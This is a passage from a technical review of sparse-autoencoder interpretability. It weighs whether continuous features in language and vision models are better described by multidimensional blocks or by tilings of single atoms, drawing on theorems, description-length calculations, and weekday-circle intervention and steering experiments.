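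If the penalty applies to the length of the whole block, the same test shows no gain from adding an atom. Shrinkage shortens the point by λ along its own direction, leaving a residual of length λ. The residual's inner product with any unit vector is at most λ, so a new atom's coefficient can stay at zero. We should expect this if a block already amounts to infinitely many atoms.

### What the ℓ1 result does not cover

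The loss in the theorem is the lowest that any encoder could achieve with a given set of atoms. A trained encoder computes its coefficients in a single step and may do worse. To lower the loss with a new atom, it has to learn to activate that atom in the right region and reduce the coefficients of the old atoms there. Training may not find the better solution that the theorem proves exists.

The feature must also be strong compared with the penalty. The theorem requires λ < t/√k, so that some points have all their coordinates above the threshold. For k = 6, the feature's length t must be at least 2.45λ. If t is below λ, the best code for every point is zero in every dictionary, so the penalty doesn't favor any of them.

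Adding atoms in arbitrary directions helps most when the data are uniform on a sphere. If the data lie only along the two axes of a plane, every point already lies along a basis atom, and adding a diagonal atom does not lower the ℓ1 penalty. If a feature takes seven discrete values, seven atoms pointing at them reach the minimum penalty, and an eighth does not lower it further. The penalty therefore favours atoms that point where the data are, which gives a tiling for a continuous feature and one atom per value for a discrete one.

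Dalili and Mahdavi don't extend the theorem to TopK autoencoders, which keep only a fixed number of the largest coefficients. These have no ℓ1 penalty to shrink the coefficients. If the feature gets k of them, a basis can reproduce it exactly, leaving no residual for another atom to reduce. Any pressure towards tiling must then come from competition for coefficients, as with L0.

The theorem also doesn't account for other uses of the atom. In a real autoencoder, an atom that moves into one feature's subspace is unavailable to other features. Whether the move lowers the total loss depends on how common and how large those other features are. Michaud and colleagues model this allocation problem.

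### When a fixed group of atoms wins

The capture theorem of Bhalla and colleagues seems to suggest the opposite. It applies when the dictionary's coherence μ, the largest overlap between any two atoms, is below 1/(2k − 1). An idealised sparse decoder is then guaranteed to reproduce a feature from k atoms that span the feature's subspace, with an error at most a constant times the autoencoder's own error.

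The decoder is orthogonal matching pursuit. It picks the atom with the largest overlap with the data, refits the coefficients of all the atoms chosen so far, subtracts their weighted sum from the data and repeats on the remainder. Suppose a point is an exact weighted sum of the k atoms in the group, and let a be the size of its largest coefficient. The atom with that coefficient overlaps the point by at least a(1 − (k − 1)μ), because the other k − 1 atoms can cancel at most (k − 1)μa. An atom outside the group overlaps the point by at most kμa. The decoder is certain to pick from the group if the first bound is larger than the second, which gives the condition μ < 1/(2k − 1). The remainder is still a weighted sum of the same k atoms, so the argument applies again at the next step.

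A dictionary with more atoms than dimensions has many codes for the same activation, so a small reconstruction error doesn't guarantee that the code uses the right group. Bhalla and colleagues therefore replace the trained encoder with matching pursuit and keep only the dictionary from training. The theorem covers one feature at a time. If m such features are active together, the same argument requires μ < 1/(2mk − 1), or μ < 1/19 for five planes.

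The condition rules out a third atom in a plane and, more generally, a (k + 1)th atom in a k-dimensional subspace. Any k + 1 atoms in such a subspace are linearly dependent, so some weighted sum of them is zero. The other k atoms must cancel the one with the largest weight, and each can cancel at most a fraction μ of it, so μ must be at least 1/k. This is larger than 1/(2k − 1) for every k above 1. The theorem therefore excludes tilings by assumption, so it doesn't show whether a decoder would choose a fixed group over a tiling if the dictionary contained both.

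A continuous tiling is the extreme case because neighbouring atoms can be almost identical. *When does OMP achieve exact recovery with continuous dictionaries?* (2019) points out that such dictionaries violate every recovery condition based on coherence. Other recovery conditions exist for them, including some that require the active atoms to be sufficiently far apart. These conditions assume the tiling and concern which of its atoms produced the data.

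The two theorems are compatible because they assume different dictionaries. Bhalla and colleagues assume that the subspace contains exactly k atoms and show that a good decoder will use them. Dalili and Mahdavi show that, with an ℓ1 penalty and a spare atom, moving that atom into the subspace lowers the loss, but the move also breaks the coherence condition. Training an autoencoder with the ℓ1 penalty therefore favors dictionaries for which capture is no longer guaranteed, unless the atoms would lower the loss more elsewhere.

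## Does the shortest description favour the block?

For a feature that varies continuously, the block gives the shorter description, but only because its dictionary is smaller. For each activation, naming one of many atoms takes about as many bits as giving a direction inside the block at the same precision. The smaller dictionary saves many bits in total but a negligible number per activation, so small changes in how we encode the dictionary or the activations can reverse the result.

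### Two-part codes

Suppose a sender wants to transmit a set of activations to a receiver. In a two-part code, the sender first transmits a hypothesis H, such as a dictionary, and then the data D, encoded with the help of H. The minimum description length principle chooses the hypothesis with the smallest total number of bits:

L(H) + L(D | H)

Grünwald, in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, illustrates the tradeoff by fitting polynomials. A polynomial of high enough degree passes through every data point and leaves no errors to send, but its coefficients take many bits. A simpler polynomial with small errors often takes fewer bits for its coefficients and errors combined.

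*Does Compression Imply Generalization* (2026) explains that any probability distribution Q gives a code that uses about −log₂ Q(x) bits for the message x, and that every code whose messages the receiver can tell apart as they arrive corresponds to a distribution in this way. For example, a message with probability 1/8 takes three bits.

Activations are real numbers, which would take infinitely many bits to send exactly. We therefore have to fix an error tolerance, and we can compare two descriptions fairly only at the same tolerance.

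### The bits in a sparse code

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, apply this idea to sparse autoencoders. The sender transmits the decoder once and the active coefficients for every activation. If the autoencoder has M latents and each coefficient takes B bits, one activation takes at most about

L0 × (B + log₂ M)

bits, where log₂ M is the cost of naming an active latent. A wider dictionary usually lowers L0 but raises log₂ M, so the shortest code tends to lie between the extremes.

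For a published GPT-2 autoencoder with 25,000 latents, 65 of them active, and 7 bits per coefficient, this comes to 1,405 bits per token. Sending all 768 entries of the activation at 7 bits each takes 5,376 bits. Ayonrinde and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is somewhat unfair, because the autoencoder explains only 93% of the variance. If the same 7% error is allowed, an ideal code for 768 independent Gaussian entries of equal variance needs only about 1,470 bits, and fewer if their variances differ. The autoencoder's code could also be about 300 bits shorter, because the order of the active latents carries no information and can be left out.

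At the sparse extreme, they consider a dictionary with one atom for every possible sequence of 128 tokens and give the description length as 13,993 bits. This figure is the product of the 7 bits for the coefficient and the 1,999 bits for naming the atom, but their formula adds them, which gives 2,006 bits. That is still more than the autoencoder's 1,405 bits but less than the dense code's 5,376.

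By this formula, memorising an actual dataset would take even fewer bits. A million activations need a million atoms, and naming one of those takes only 20 bits. The full description is long because it includes the dictionary, which takes as many bits to send as the activations themselves. Ayonrinde and colleagues leave out the dictionary because its size doesn't grow with the number of samples. That is reasonable for a dictionary of fixed width, but it removes the main difference between a block and a tiling. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello, 2026) also leaves out the dictionary and measures description length by L0 alone, so a tiling with one active atom scores 1 however many atoms it contains.

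Even when the description length leaves out the dictionary itself, the log₂ M term can stop the dictionary from growing too wide. Ayonrinde and colleagues trained autoencoders of different widths on MNIST, which contains images of handwritten digits, and compared the ones that had the same reconstruction error. Narrow dictionaries with many active latents learned small fragments of digits, while very wide ones with few active latents learned something close to whole digits from the dataset. The shortest description came from a dictionary between these extremes, whose latents resembled pen strokes that several digits share.

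### When a finer split takes more bits

When features split, the dictionary with the lower L0 does not always have the shorter description. In an example from the same paper, two on/off features A and B each add a fixed vector to the activation. A dictionary can hold one latent for each feature, or three latents that never fire together: one for A alone, one for B alone, and one for both. The three-latent version always has a lower L0, because it uses one latent instead of two when both features are present.

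Suppose that A and B are each on 10% of the time. If they are independent, splitting lowers the average L0 from 0.20 to 0.19 but lengthens the code from 0.938 bits to 0.954. If they are on together 5% of the time, splitting shortens the code to 0.859 bits. The two codes are the same length when A and B are on together about 2.5% of the time.

These description lengths assume that the sender encodes each latent separately. Ayonrinde and colleagues require this because they want people to understand each latent without reference to the others. Encoding all the latents together would take the same number of bits for both versions, since each version determines which of the four cases occurred. When A and B are on together 5% of the time, this joint code takes 0.848 bits. So the split has a longer description only because the code doesn't use the relationships between latents.

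The same paper notes that a code can exploit such relationships by sending some latents only when another is active. With a block, for example, the sender first signals whether the block is active and sends its coordinates only if it is.

A short code also might not match the features that produced the data. In Mencattini and colleagues' model, an autoencoder with limited width and few active latents reduces its error by merging concepts that often occur together. Requiring each latent to represent a single concept then increases either the error or the number of active latents.

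### Naming a tile costs as much as giving a direction

Suppose a feature has length 1 and takes every direction in a k-dimensional subspace. A tiling with one active atom needs about (1/ε)^(k−1) atoms to bring every point within a tolerance of ε, as the covering argument of Dalili and Mahdavi implies. Naming one of these N atoms takes

log₂ N ≈ (k − 1) log₂(1/ε)

bits, plus a constant that doesn't depend on ε.

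With a block, the receiver already knows the subspace, so the sender only has to specify where the point lies on the sphere of possible directions. They can agree on a numbered grid of directions fine enough to meet the tolerance. The smallest such grid has exactly as many points as the smallest tiling, because both must cover the same sphere with caps of the same size, so the block also takes log₂ N bits. If the feature's length varies, both descriptions need one more number, either the atom's coefficient or the norm of the block's coordinate vector.

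*Generative Rate-Distortion-Perception Theory on Riemannian Manifolds* (2026) gives the same scaling for points spread uniformly over a sphere. When the error is small, halving it takes one extra bit per dimension of the sphere's surface. For a circle this is one bit, whether we use it to double the number of atoms or to give the angle more precisely.

The equivalence also holds when two neighbouring atoms of a ring are active. The choice of atoms identifies an arc, and the coefficients locate the point within it. When N doubles, identifying the arc takes one more bit and locating the point within it takes one fewer. The simple formula doesn't account for this because it uses the same number of bits for every coefficient and encodes each atom's identity separately.

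For example, with the GPT-2 settings of 25,000 atoms and 7 bits per coefficient, the simple formula gives 43 bits for two neighbouring atoms. A block of two from a dictionary of 12,500 blocks takes 30 bits, including an extra sign bit for each coordinate. But once the receiver has decoded one atom of the ring, the other must be one of its two neighbours, so identifying it takes one bit instead of 14.6. The two atoms then also take 30 bits.

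A penalty of p for each active block favours the block over any finite ring, but it leaves out the bits needed to encode the coordinates. Fel and colleagues derive a penalty that includes them. They assume that a block is usually off and that, when it is on, its coordinates form a random point in a ball of radius R. The penalty for using the block then depends on the logarithm of the ball's volume. For a block with k coordinates, this volume grows as R^k, so a larger block has to remove more error to be worth using.

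A penalty based on volume changes with the unit of length. Stating a tolerance ε, in the same unit, solves this problem. About (R/ε)^k balls of radius ε fit into a k-dimensional block of radius R, so locating a point to within ε takes about k log₂(R/ε) bits. About (k − 1) log₂(R/ε) of these bits give the point's direction, and the remaining log₂(R/ε) give its length.

### The dictionary breaks the tie

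To describe a tiling, we have to specify N unit vectors, each with d − 1 free numbers, for a total of N(d − 1). For a block, we only have to specify its k-dimensional subspace, which takes k(d − k) numbers. This is because we can reach any nearby subspace by tilting each of the k axes towards the d − k dimensions outside it, and rotating the axes within the subspace doesn't change it.

With n samples, we can usually estimate a parameter only to within about 1/√n, so sending it more precisely is pointless. This precision takes ½ log₂ n bits. Rissanen proved in 1984 that a two-part code that uses this many bits per parameter is close to optimal on average, a result that *A Probabilistic Approach to Lexical Semantic Knowledge Acquisition and Structural Disambiguation* presents in its introduction to the method.

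For a circle in a 768-dimensional activation space, 12 atoms have 9,204 free numbers and a single block, the plane containing the circle, has 1,532. With a million samples, each number takes about 10 bits, so the block saves about 76,000 bits, or only 0.08 bits per sample. Each atom is active in only a twelfth of the samples, so we know its direction less precisely, and allowing for this reduces the saving to about 60,000 bits.

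For d = 768, the table shows how the difference grows with dimension. It uses the earlier estimates of how many atoms a tiling needs when one atom is active and its coefficient can take either sign. The bits per activation include the sign but not the feature's length.

| Subspace dimension k | Tolerance | Atoms N | Bits per activation, tiling or block | Numbers in the tiling's dictionary | Numbers in the block |
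|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10% | 16 | 5.0 | 12,000 | 1,532 |
| 2 | 1% | 160 | 8.3 | 120,000 | 1,532 |
| 3 | 10% | 200 | 8.6 | 150,000 | 2,295 |
| 3 | 1% | 20,000 | 15.3 | 15 million | 2,295 |
| 6 | 10% | 290,000 | 19.1 | 220 million | 4,572 |
| 6 | 1% | 29 billion | 35.8 | 22 trillion | 4,572 |

The size of the dictionary rules out a fine tiling in six dimensions at any realistic number of samples, but in two dimensions the difference in dictionary size is small enough that other parts of the code can easily outweigh it.

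### Why a total can decide when an average cannot

The block's saving for the circle grows with the logarithm of the number of samples, n, so the saving per sample shrinks as n grows. With 10,000 samples, the block saves 51,000 bits, or about 5 per sample. With a billion, it saves 115,000 bits, or about 0.0001 per sample.

The choice between hypotheses depends on the total difference in description length. Code lengths correspond to probabilities, so a description that is 20 bits shorter assigns the data and dictionary together about a million times more probability, whether those bits are saved over 20 samples or a billion. If the two descriptions use the same number of bits for each activation, a saving of 76,000 bits is therefore overwhelming evidence for the block.

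But the block's advantage depends on the two descriptions using almost the same number of bits per activation. With a million samples, a tiling that saves 0.1 bits per activation gives the shorter total description, and more data increases its lead. This could happen if the feature's values form clusters, since the atoms can then point at them. Differences between training runs could also change the code length by more than 0.08 bits per activation when the code uses over a thousand. Studies that report average bits per token can't detect such a small saving.

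### The cost of the dictionary depends on its code

The figure of 76,000 bits applies if we send each of the 12 atoms as an unrelated vector in 768 dimensions. We could use fewer bits by sending the plane first and then one angle for each atom. The 12 angles take only about 120 bits, and if the atoms are evenly spaced, a single angle is enough. In three dimensions, 200 atoms need about 1.5 million bits more than the block if we send them separately, but only about 4,000 more if we send the subspace first.

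According to Grünwald, the main weakness of two-part codes is that the choice between hypotheses can become arbitrary. A hypothesis gives a natural way to encode the data, but the hypothesis itself can have a long description under one code and a short one under another.

For the circle, nearly all of the saving in description length comes from recognising that the atoms lie in one plane, so any good code will specify the plane. The choice between listing 12 angles within the plane and letting the coordinates vary freely then changes the total by only 120 bits. That would decide which description is shorter if everything else were exactly equal, but a difference of 0.0001 bits in encoding each activation would have just as large an effect.

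With a prequential code, we don't have to choose a code for the dictionary. The sender and receiver fit the same model to the activations already sent and use it to encode the next one. *Does Compression Imply Generalization* describes both prequential and two-part codes as universal codes, which are nearly as short as the code from the best-fitting member of a family of models. Twelve unrelated atoms would take more data to learn than one plane, so the model with atoms would encode the early activations less efficiently. But a fitting procedure that looks for atoms in a common plane would reduce this difference by learning them faster. The comparison therefore depends on the choice of fitting procedure, just as it depends on the choice of dictionary code when we use a two-part code.

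### An older method for mixtures of subspaces

Ma, Derksen and colleagues (2006), in *Segmentation of Multivariate Mixed Data via Lossy Data Coding and Compression*, used description length to divide data among subspaces long before anyone applied it to sparse autoencoders. They put n vectors of d entries into a matrix V and allow a mean squared error of ε². If the vectors have mean zero, encoding them as one group takes

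((n + d)/2) log₂ det(I + (d/(ε²n)) V Vᵀ)

bits. To derive this, they count how many balls of radius ε fit into the region that the data occupy. Each vector then takes as many bits as it takes to name a ball, which is the same equivalence between naming a tile and giving coordinates. The factor n covers the vectors, and the extra d covers the principal axes of the region, which play the part of the dictionary.

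If the data form several groups, the sender also has to specify which group each vector belongs to. The method starts with every vector in its own group and repeatedly merges the two groups whose merger saves the most bits, until no merger shortens the description. Because a group can have any dimension, the same formula covers both subspaces and isolated points, so the description lengths of blocks and tilings can be compared directly.

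Ma and colleagues tested the method on five synthetic mixtures of subspaces with different dimensions, setting the tolerance to the true noise level. The method found the correct number of subspaces and their dimensions in all 25 trials of each mixture. The result depends on the tolerance. For points from two lines and a plane, a very small tolerance left every point in its own group, a larger one produced a single three-dimensional group, and one near the noise level produced the correct three groups. An even larger tolerance merged everything into one group again.

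This method can't analyse activations directly, because it assigns each vector to one subspace, but an activation is a sum of points from several. However, the textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) adds an L0 penalty to the same measure of coding length to obtain a training objective for sparse autoencoders.

### The description-length sweep on DINOv3

Fel and colleagues extend the calculation to sums of blocks. If s of G blocks are active, the average number of bits per activation is

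log₂ C(G, s) + L(code) + L(residual) + L(dictionary)/n

The first term is the number of bits needed to identify the active blocks, where C(G, s) is the number of ways to choose s blocks from G. The dictionary takes ½ G k(d − k) log₂ n bits, divided among the n samples.

They estimate the code and residual terms from variances. For each block, they find the principal axes of its coordinates and measure the variance σ² along each axis when the block is active. If δ is the tolerated squared error in each direction, an axis costs

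½ log₂(1 + σ²/δ)

bits, weighted by how often the block is active. The residual has a similar sum over all its directions.

To choose the tolerance, they rounded DINOv3 activations more and more coarsely and passed them to linear classifiers trained on the original activations. Performance on image classification and segmentation barely fell until the rounding removed about 20% of the variance, but depth estimation needed about 90% of the variance to keep 95% of its accuracy. They used the 20% tolerance for their main comparison and repeated it at 10%, 5% and 1%.

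They applied the formula to all 288 dictionaries from their reconstruction comparison. In one of the three designs, the atoms within each block are perpendicular unit vectors, and the encoder uses the same directions as the decoder. Its descriptions were shortest with blocks of two to four atoms, usually about three. A second design, with a separate encoder and fewer constraints on the decoder, did best with blocks of one to three, so in some settings single atoms gave the shortest description. The third design, which used the group lasso penalty, tolerated the largest blocks but left larger residuals.

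For all three designs, the best block size decreased as the number of blocks grew. Fel and colleagues caution that the minima are shallow and the grid of settings is coarse, so they are more confident in the general preference for blocks than in any particular size.

### Do blocks and single atoms get equal resources?

The reported curves again compare dictionaries with equal numbers of blocks and active blocks, so a dictionary with blocks of four has four times as many atoms and active coefficients as one with single atoms. Both use the same number of bits to identify the active blocks, so the larger blocks can give a shorter description only if their smaller residual saves more bits than their extra atoms and coefficients add. A single-atom dictionary might also improve if it had more atoms and coefficients.

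The sweep includes settings that would allow a fairer comparison. For example, 8,192 blocks of four with 16 active have as many atoms and active coefficients as 32,768 single atoms with 64 active. Fel and colleagues don't report this comparison, but two of the four terms are easy to calculate. Naming the active units takes about 164 bits for the blocks and 664 for the single atoms. The dictionaries are almost the same size, with 25.0 million free numbers for the blocks and 25.1 million for the single atoms. To make up the 500-bit difference in naming, the single atoms would need smaller residuals or coefficients that take fewer bits.

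By this formula, the blocks might well give the shorter description in the fairer comparison too. But 664 bits is the right length only if every set of 64 atoms is equally likely. Atoms that tile the same feature or span the same subspace tend to fire in predictable combinations, and a code fitted to these combinations would name them in fewer bits, as in the example of the two neighbouring atoms. Some of the 500 bits would then arise because the code for single atoms leaves out relationships that the block code includes.

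The formula for the residual also favours dictionaries with more coefficients. An ideal Gaussian code uses no bits for a direction whose variance is within the tolerance. Fel and colleagues use a smoother formula, which assigns half a bit to a direction whose variance equals the tolerance. Across 768 directions, this could add up to 384 bits, more than twice the number needed to identify 16 of 8,192 blocks. Larger blocks can reduce these extra bits by fitting the data more closely than the tolerance requires.

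### A Gaussian code overcharges a circle

The formula for the code term treats the coordinates in a block as Gaussian. Ma and colleagues prove that their version of this formula gives an upper bound for any set of vectors, whatever their distribution. The bound can be much too high for data on a curve.

On a circle of radius 1, each coordinate has a variance of ½. An ideal Gaussian code with a total squared error of D takes log₂(1/D) bits, because it treats the point as free to move in two dimensions. But a single angle determines the point. Riegler, Koliander and Bölcskei (2018), in *Rate-Distortion Theory for General Sets and Measures*, derive a lower bound on the bits needed for data on sets of this kind. For a uniform circle and a small error, it approaches

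½ log₂(1/D) + 0.60

bits. Halving D therefore adds one bit to the Gaussian code but only half a bit to the best code for a circle. At an error of 20%, the Gaussian code takes 2.3 bits and the best code about 1.7. At 1%, they take 6.6 and 3.9.

The extra bits a Gaussian code uses for the block are enough to reverse the choice between a block and a tiling. Suppose we divide the circle into 12 equal arcs and represent every point by the mean of its arc. Naming the arc takes 3.58 bits per point and leaves a squared error of 2.3%. For the same error, a block with a Gaussian code takes 5.46 bits per point. Over a million samples, the tiling saves 1.9 million bits, about 25 times what the block saves on its dictionary. For the same reason, the version of Ma and colleagues' method that allows groups with nonzero means would cut a circle into arcs, given enough data and a small enough tolerance.

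The block regains its advantage if the sender encodes the angle instead of two Gaussian coordinates. Naming one of 12 angles also takes 3.58 bits, so the two descriptions again use the same number of bits per activation, and the block's is shorter overall because its dictionary is smaller. The receiver then has to know that the data lie on a circle, but describing the circle's radius takes only a few more bits. A more complicated curve takes more bits to describe, but encoding the angle also saves more. A Gaussian code treats points on the earlier curve with coordinates cos θ, sin θ, cos 2θ and sin 2θ as free to move in four dimensions, so the number of extra bits it uses grows three times as fast as for the circle when we reduce the tolerance.

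In the DINOv3 sweep, the Gaussian code therefore penalises blocks that contain curved features, especially large ones. This can't explain why blocks of two to four gave shorter descriptions than single atoms, and it may have made the best block size look too small. The extra atoms and coefficients and the smoothed residual term bias the comparison towards blocks. We can't tell which bias is larger without a comparison at equal resources and a better model of how the coordinates are distributed.

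## When is a feature multidimensional and when is it a set of separate directions?

A block describes a feature better than separate atoms do if the feature's values fill the space between the atoms and later layers of the network use those intermediate values. The number of characters in a line of text, which some models track, seems to meet both conditions, while weekday names seem to meet neither, even though they lie on a circle in language models.

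### Spread values and clustered values

Seven atoms can reproduce seven discrete values exactly with only one atom active at a time. If the values cover the whole circle instead, seven evenly spaced atoms with non-negative coefficients, still used one at a time, leave 6.5% of the variance unexplained, and the error at the worst points is 43% of their length.

Real clusters have some width, so one atom per cluster is enough only when the tolerance is larger than that width. The choice between one block and many atoms therefore depends on how wide the clusters are compared with the distance between them.

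Clustering also affects description length. If each cluster is 6° wide and the centres are 51° apart, naming the cluster first saves about 3.1 bits per activation over a code that treats all angles as equally likely, compared with the 0.08 bits that the block's smaller dictionary saved for the earlier circle with 12 atoms. But a block can also use a distribution of angles with a peak at each cluster, and then it takes no more bits than the atoms. Clustering is therefore evidence against coordinates that vary freely but not against the plane, since a block whose angle takes seven values is the same hypothesis as a set of seven atoms in a known plane.

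### Seven weekdays in one plane

If the weekdays are evenly spaced on a circle, neighbouring days are 51.4° apart. The inner product between two days' directions is then 0.62 for neighbouring days, −0.22 for days two apart and −0.90 for days three apart. In Llama-3.1-8B, Gupta and colleagues measured angles of 44° to 60° between the average activations of neighbouring days. The shortest closed path through the seven averages visits the days in calendar order.

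Seven latents can each be active on a different day even though their atoms lie in the same plane. A latent that projects onto Monday's direction gets 1 on Monday and 0.62 on Sunday and Tuesday. An offset of −0.62 therefore keeps it at zero on every day except Monday.

The resulting code records which day it is and how strongly the activation represents it, but not the order of the days. That order is in the angles between the dictionary's atoms, so someone who keeps only a list of labelled latents loses it. Seven mutually perpendicular atoms would give the same codes with no order. The block's coordinates do place Tuesday between Monday and Wednesday, but they don't show that only seven angles occur unless we also record how the angles are distributed.

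The order is unlikely to be an accident, because seven points can go around a circle in 360 orders, counting mirror images as one. The shared plane also shortens the dictionary, as it did for the ring of 12 atoms. Neither fact establishes that the model computes with the circle. Gupta and colleagues cite work showing that correlations in the training data can produce cyclic arrangements.

The plane may also leave out a dimension. In GPT-2, Engels and colleagues found that the circle widens along a third direction, which they interpret as intensity, so the data resemble a cone. Each day is then roughly a ray on the cone, which a single atom with a varying coefficient can represent.

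### When a feature is reducible

Engels and colleagues propose a statistical definition of a multidimensional feature. They rotate and shift the feature's coordinates, then split them into two groups, a and b. The feature is reducible if some rotation and shift makes either of these true:

- The distribution is separable, meaning that p(a, b) = p(a) p(b). Knowing a then gives no information about b. Their example is the latitude and longitude of places.
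- The distribution is a mixture of two parts that don't overlap, one of which has fewer dimensions. In that part, b is always zero. Their example is the breed of a dog, with one perpendicular direction for each breed.

A feature is irreducible if no rotation and shift splits it into statistically independent parts or into a mixture where one part has lower dimension. A uniform distribution on a circle is irreducible. Its coordinates are dependent, because knowing one leaves at most two possible values for the other, and it has no lower-dimensional part, because no straight line contains more than two of its points.

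Real data rarely meet these conditions exactly, so they define two indices. The separability index is the smallest mutual information between a and b over all rotations:

S(f) = min I(a; b)

Mutual information is the number of bits one variable gives about another, so a low score suggests two independent features. To estimate it for a plane, they try 1,000 angles and sort the points into a 40 × 40 grid at each one.

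The mixture index measures how much of the data fits in a thin band around a line, or around a hyperplane in higher dimensions:

M(f) = max P(|v·f + c| < ε√E[(v·f + c)²])

Here v sets the direction of the band and c sets its position, and the search varies both to find the band that contains the most data. The band's width depends on ε, which they set to 0.1. A high score suggests a mixture. In their synthetic examples, they interpret a score of 0.64 to mean that a mixture is likely and 0.18 to mean that it is unlikely.

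They applied both tests to 1,000 groups of similar latents from a GPT-2 autoencoder, using the activations that each group reconstructs. They scored up to four planes per group and averaged the results. When they ranked the groups by S × (1 − M), weekdays came 9th, years of the twentieth century 15th and months 28th. When they combined the two scores differently, weekdays came 8th, years 12th and months 105th.

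### What the indices miss

These rankings are evidence that the weekday latents share a plane and don't separate into two independent coordinates. They aren't evidence that the values are continuous, because the indices barely distinguish a few points on a circle from the whole circle. The table gives the scores for ideal, noise-free data, computed with the same ε and grid.

| Values in the plane | Mixture index | Separability index (bits) |
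|---|---|---|
| Seven evenly spaced points | 0.29 | 1.95 |
| Twelve evenly spaced points | 0.25 | 1.58 |
| The whole circle | 0.22 | 2.5 |

The score for seven points is 2/7, because the best band contains two of them. Engels and colleagues treat separability scores below 0.5 bits as a sign of independent parts, so all three arrangements look irreducible. Under the exact definition, however, the seven points are a mixture, because a line through two of them contains 2/7 of the data and has only one dimension. By the same argument, any finite set of points in a plane is a mixture, however much it resembles a ring.

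The tests would therefore miss a tiling that consisted of many separate features. Suppose a network had 50 unrelated features that never occurred together, with directions evenly spaced around one plane. Few of these directions would fit into any one band, so the tests would classify the plane as a single irreducible feature. If the same 50 features had perpendicular directions, a hyperplane could contain 49 of them and the mixture index would be 0.98. For seven weekdays, the index is 0.29 in a plane and 0.86 with perpendicular directions. The codes are identical in both cases, so the difference in the index comes from the angles between atoms.

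Some continuous features are also reducible under the definition. If a feature's two coordinates are independent Gaussian variables with equal variance, they remain independent under every rotation. The feature therefore counts as two one-dimensional features, but the distribution doesn't determine which two directions to use. Describing the feature as one two-dimensional block avoids this arbitrary choice.

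Engels and colleagues also tested only planes, so they might have missed features that need four or six dimensions. They note that their definitions are purely statistical and involve no interventions. In an appendix, they consider a definition based on what the network computes. Under this definition, a subspace represents a task variable if replacing an activation's component in that subspace with the component from another prompt always produces the other prompt's answer. The representation is multidimensional if the smallest such subspace has more than one dimension. They didn't adopt this as their main definition because it requires a specific set of prompts, which rules out an unsupervised search.

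### Linear layers can't treat the atoms separately

To see whether a network uses a plane as a plane, we have to consider what later layers can do with it. They first read an activation through a matrix, which is a linear step. If a linear readout gives r₁ for the direction at 0° and r₂ for the direction at 90°, it must give

r₁ cos θ + r₂ sin θ

at every other angle θ. Its responses to two weekdays therefore determine its responses to the other five. At this step, the network can't treat seven directions in a plane as seven separate inputs.

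A network can treat the days separately after a nonlinear step, such as a ReLU. For example, a neuron that reads along Monday's direction with an offset of −0.62 responds only within 51° of Monday. Seven such neurons, one for each day, cover the circle, and later layers can use their outputs to respond to each day separately. So a network could represent the days of the week in a plane and still use them as seven separate features.

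### Interventions on the weekday circle

Engels and colleagues tested whether models use the circle to answer questions such as which day is two days from Monday. Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 weekday questions and 125 of 144 month questions correctly, and Llama 3 8B got 29 and 143 right. GPT-2 got 8 and 10 right, about as many as by chance, although it also has circles for weekdays and months. Finding a circle in a model therefore doesn't show that the model can calculate with it.

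They first reduced the activations for the day's name to the five directions of greatest variance. They then fitted a linear map from these directions that sends each day to its position on a unit circle. To test whether the model uses the circle's plane, they moved the activation to another day's position and set everything outside the plane to its average over all prompts. If the model uses the plane, its answer should change to the one for the new day. They ran 294 tests for weekdays and 1,584 for months. In early layers, this intervention had almost the same effect as replacing the whole activation with one from a prompt about the new day.

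At layer 8 of Mistral, the plane found from the autoencoder's latents worked nearly as well as one fitted directly to the activations. It lowered the original answer's score to 2.01 below the new answer's on average, compared with 2.58 for the fitted plane. Applied at layer 6, the autoencoder's plane still gave a difference of 2.32, while the fitted plane had almost no effect.

These tests show that the plane carries enough information to identify the day, but they use only seven points on the circle. In another experiment, the same researchers moved the activation to points throughout a disc with twice the circle's radius, at 100 different angles. Mistral's top answer depended mainly on the angle. This fits a model that reads the angle, but it also fits seven detectors that each respond to a sector of the disc. The top answer alone can't distinguish these two explanations, because it is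 always one of a few days.

### Smooth steering between values

Other experiments measure how the output changes between known values. Bhalla and colleagues took activations from layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B for prompts about temperature, age, year, colour and day. For each concept, they sorted the values into 5 to 10 bins, averaged the activations in each bin, and placed 5 to 10 points on the straight line between each pair of neighbouring averages. They moved the activation of a base prompt through these points. For temperature, the prompt ended with ", which is", and they tracked the probabilities of seven words from "freezing" to "burning". The probabilities changed smoothly and predictably along the path.

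Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, compared two kinds of path at layer 28 of the same model, a smooth curve through the averages for all the days and a straight line between the first day and the last. Moving along the curve shifted probability from each day to the next, while moving along the straight line made it jump between days that aren't neighbours.

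They also fitted a curve through the model's normal outputs and measured how far the steered outputs strayed from it. The total deviation for weekdays was 0.34 when they steered along the curved path and 0.93 along the straight line; for months, it was 0.36 and 1.09. But the fitted output curve also interpolates between averages, so between Monday and Tuesday, an output counts as natural if it resembles a blend of the normal outputs for the two days. The curved path through the averages also isn't always the best one. In an example from July to September, *Riemannian-Manifold Steering* (2026) found that a shorter learned path stayed closer to normal outputs at every point.

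A physical variable gives a clearer test because its intermediate values certainly exist. Wurgaft and colleagues trained a small network to predict video frames of a car driving out of a valley, then steered its activations from one car position to another. When they steered along the fitted curve, the car moved smoothly up the hill in the predicted frames, but when they steered along a straight line, it blurred or appeared in an ambiguous place before jumping to its destination.

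These results are good evidence against treating a single straight direction as the whole feature, but weaker evidence against local detectors, which can also produce smooth changes. Halfway between Monday and Tuesday, the Monday neuron described above and its Tuesday counterpart each respond at 74% of their peak. As the activation moves closer to Tuesday, the Monday neuron's response falls and the Tuesday neuron's rises. This overlap could produce a smooth change in the output even if no later layer uses the angle.

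### Seven states or a continuous ring

A note by Anthropic suggests testing whether the representation is continuous. If a model represents midnight on Tuesday as a point between Tuesday and Wednesday, that favours one multidimensional feature. Engels and colleagues found such shifts in Mistral 7B, where "very early" moved a day's representation towards the previous day and "very late" moved it towards the next. They also found that Mistral places the weekend between Saturday and Sunday, and winter between December and January.

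Gupta and colleagues reproduced the shifts for time of day in Llama-3.1-8B but found them small. Across 22 clock times, a day's position moved by at most 6.3°. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "notably dusty", produced shifts of similar size. Most of the variation with clock time lay along a direction nearly perpendicular to the weekday plane.

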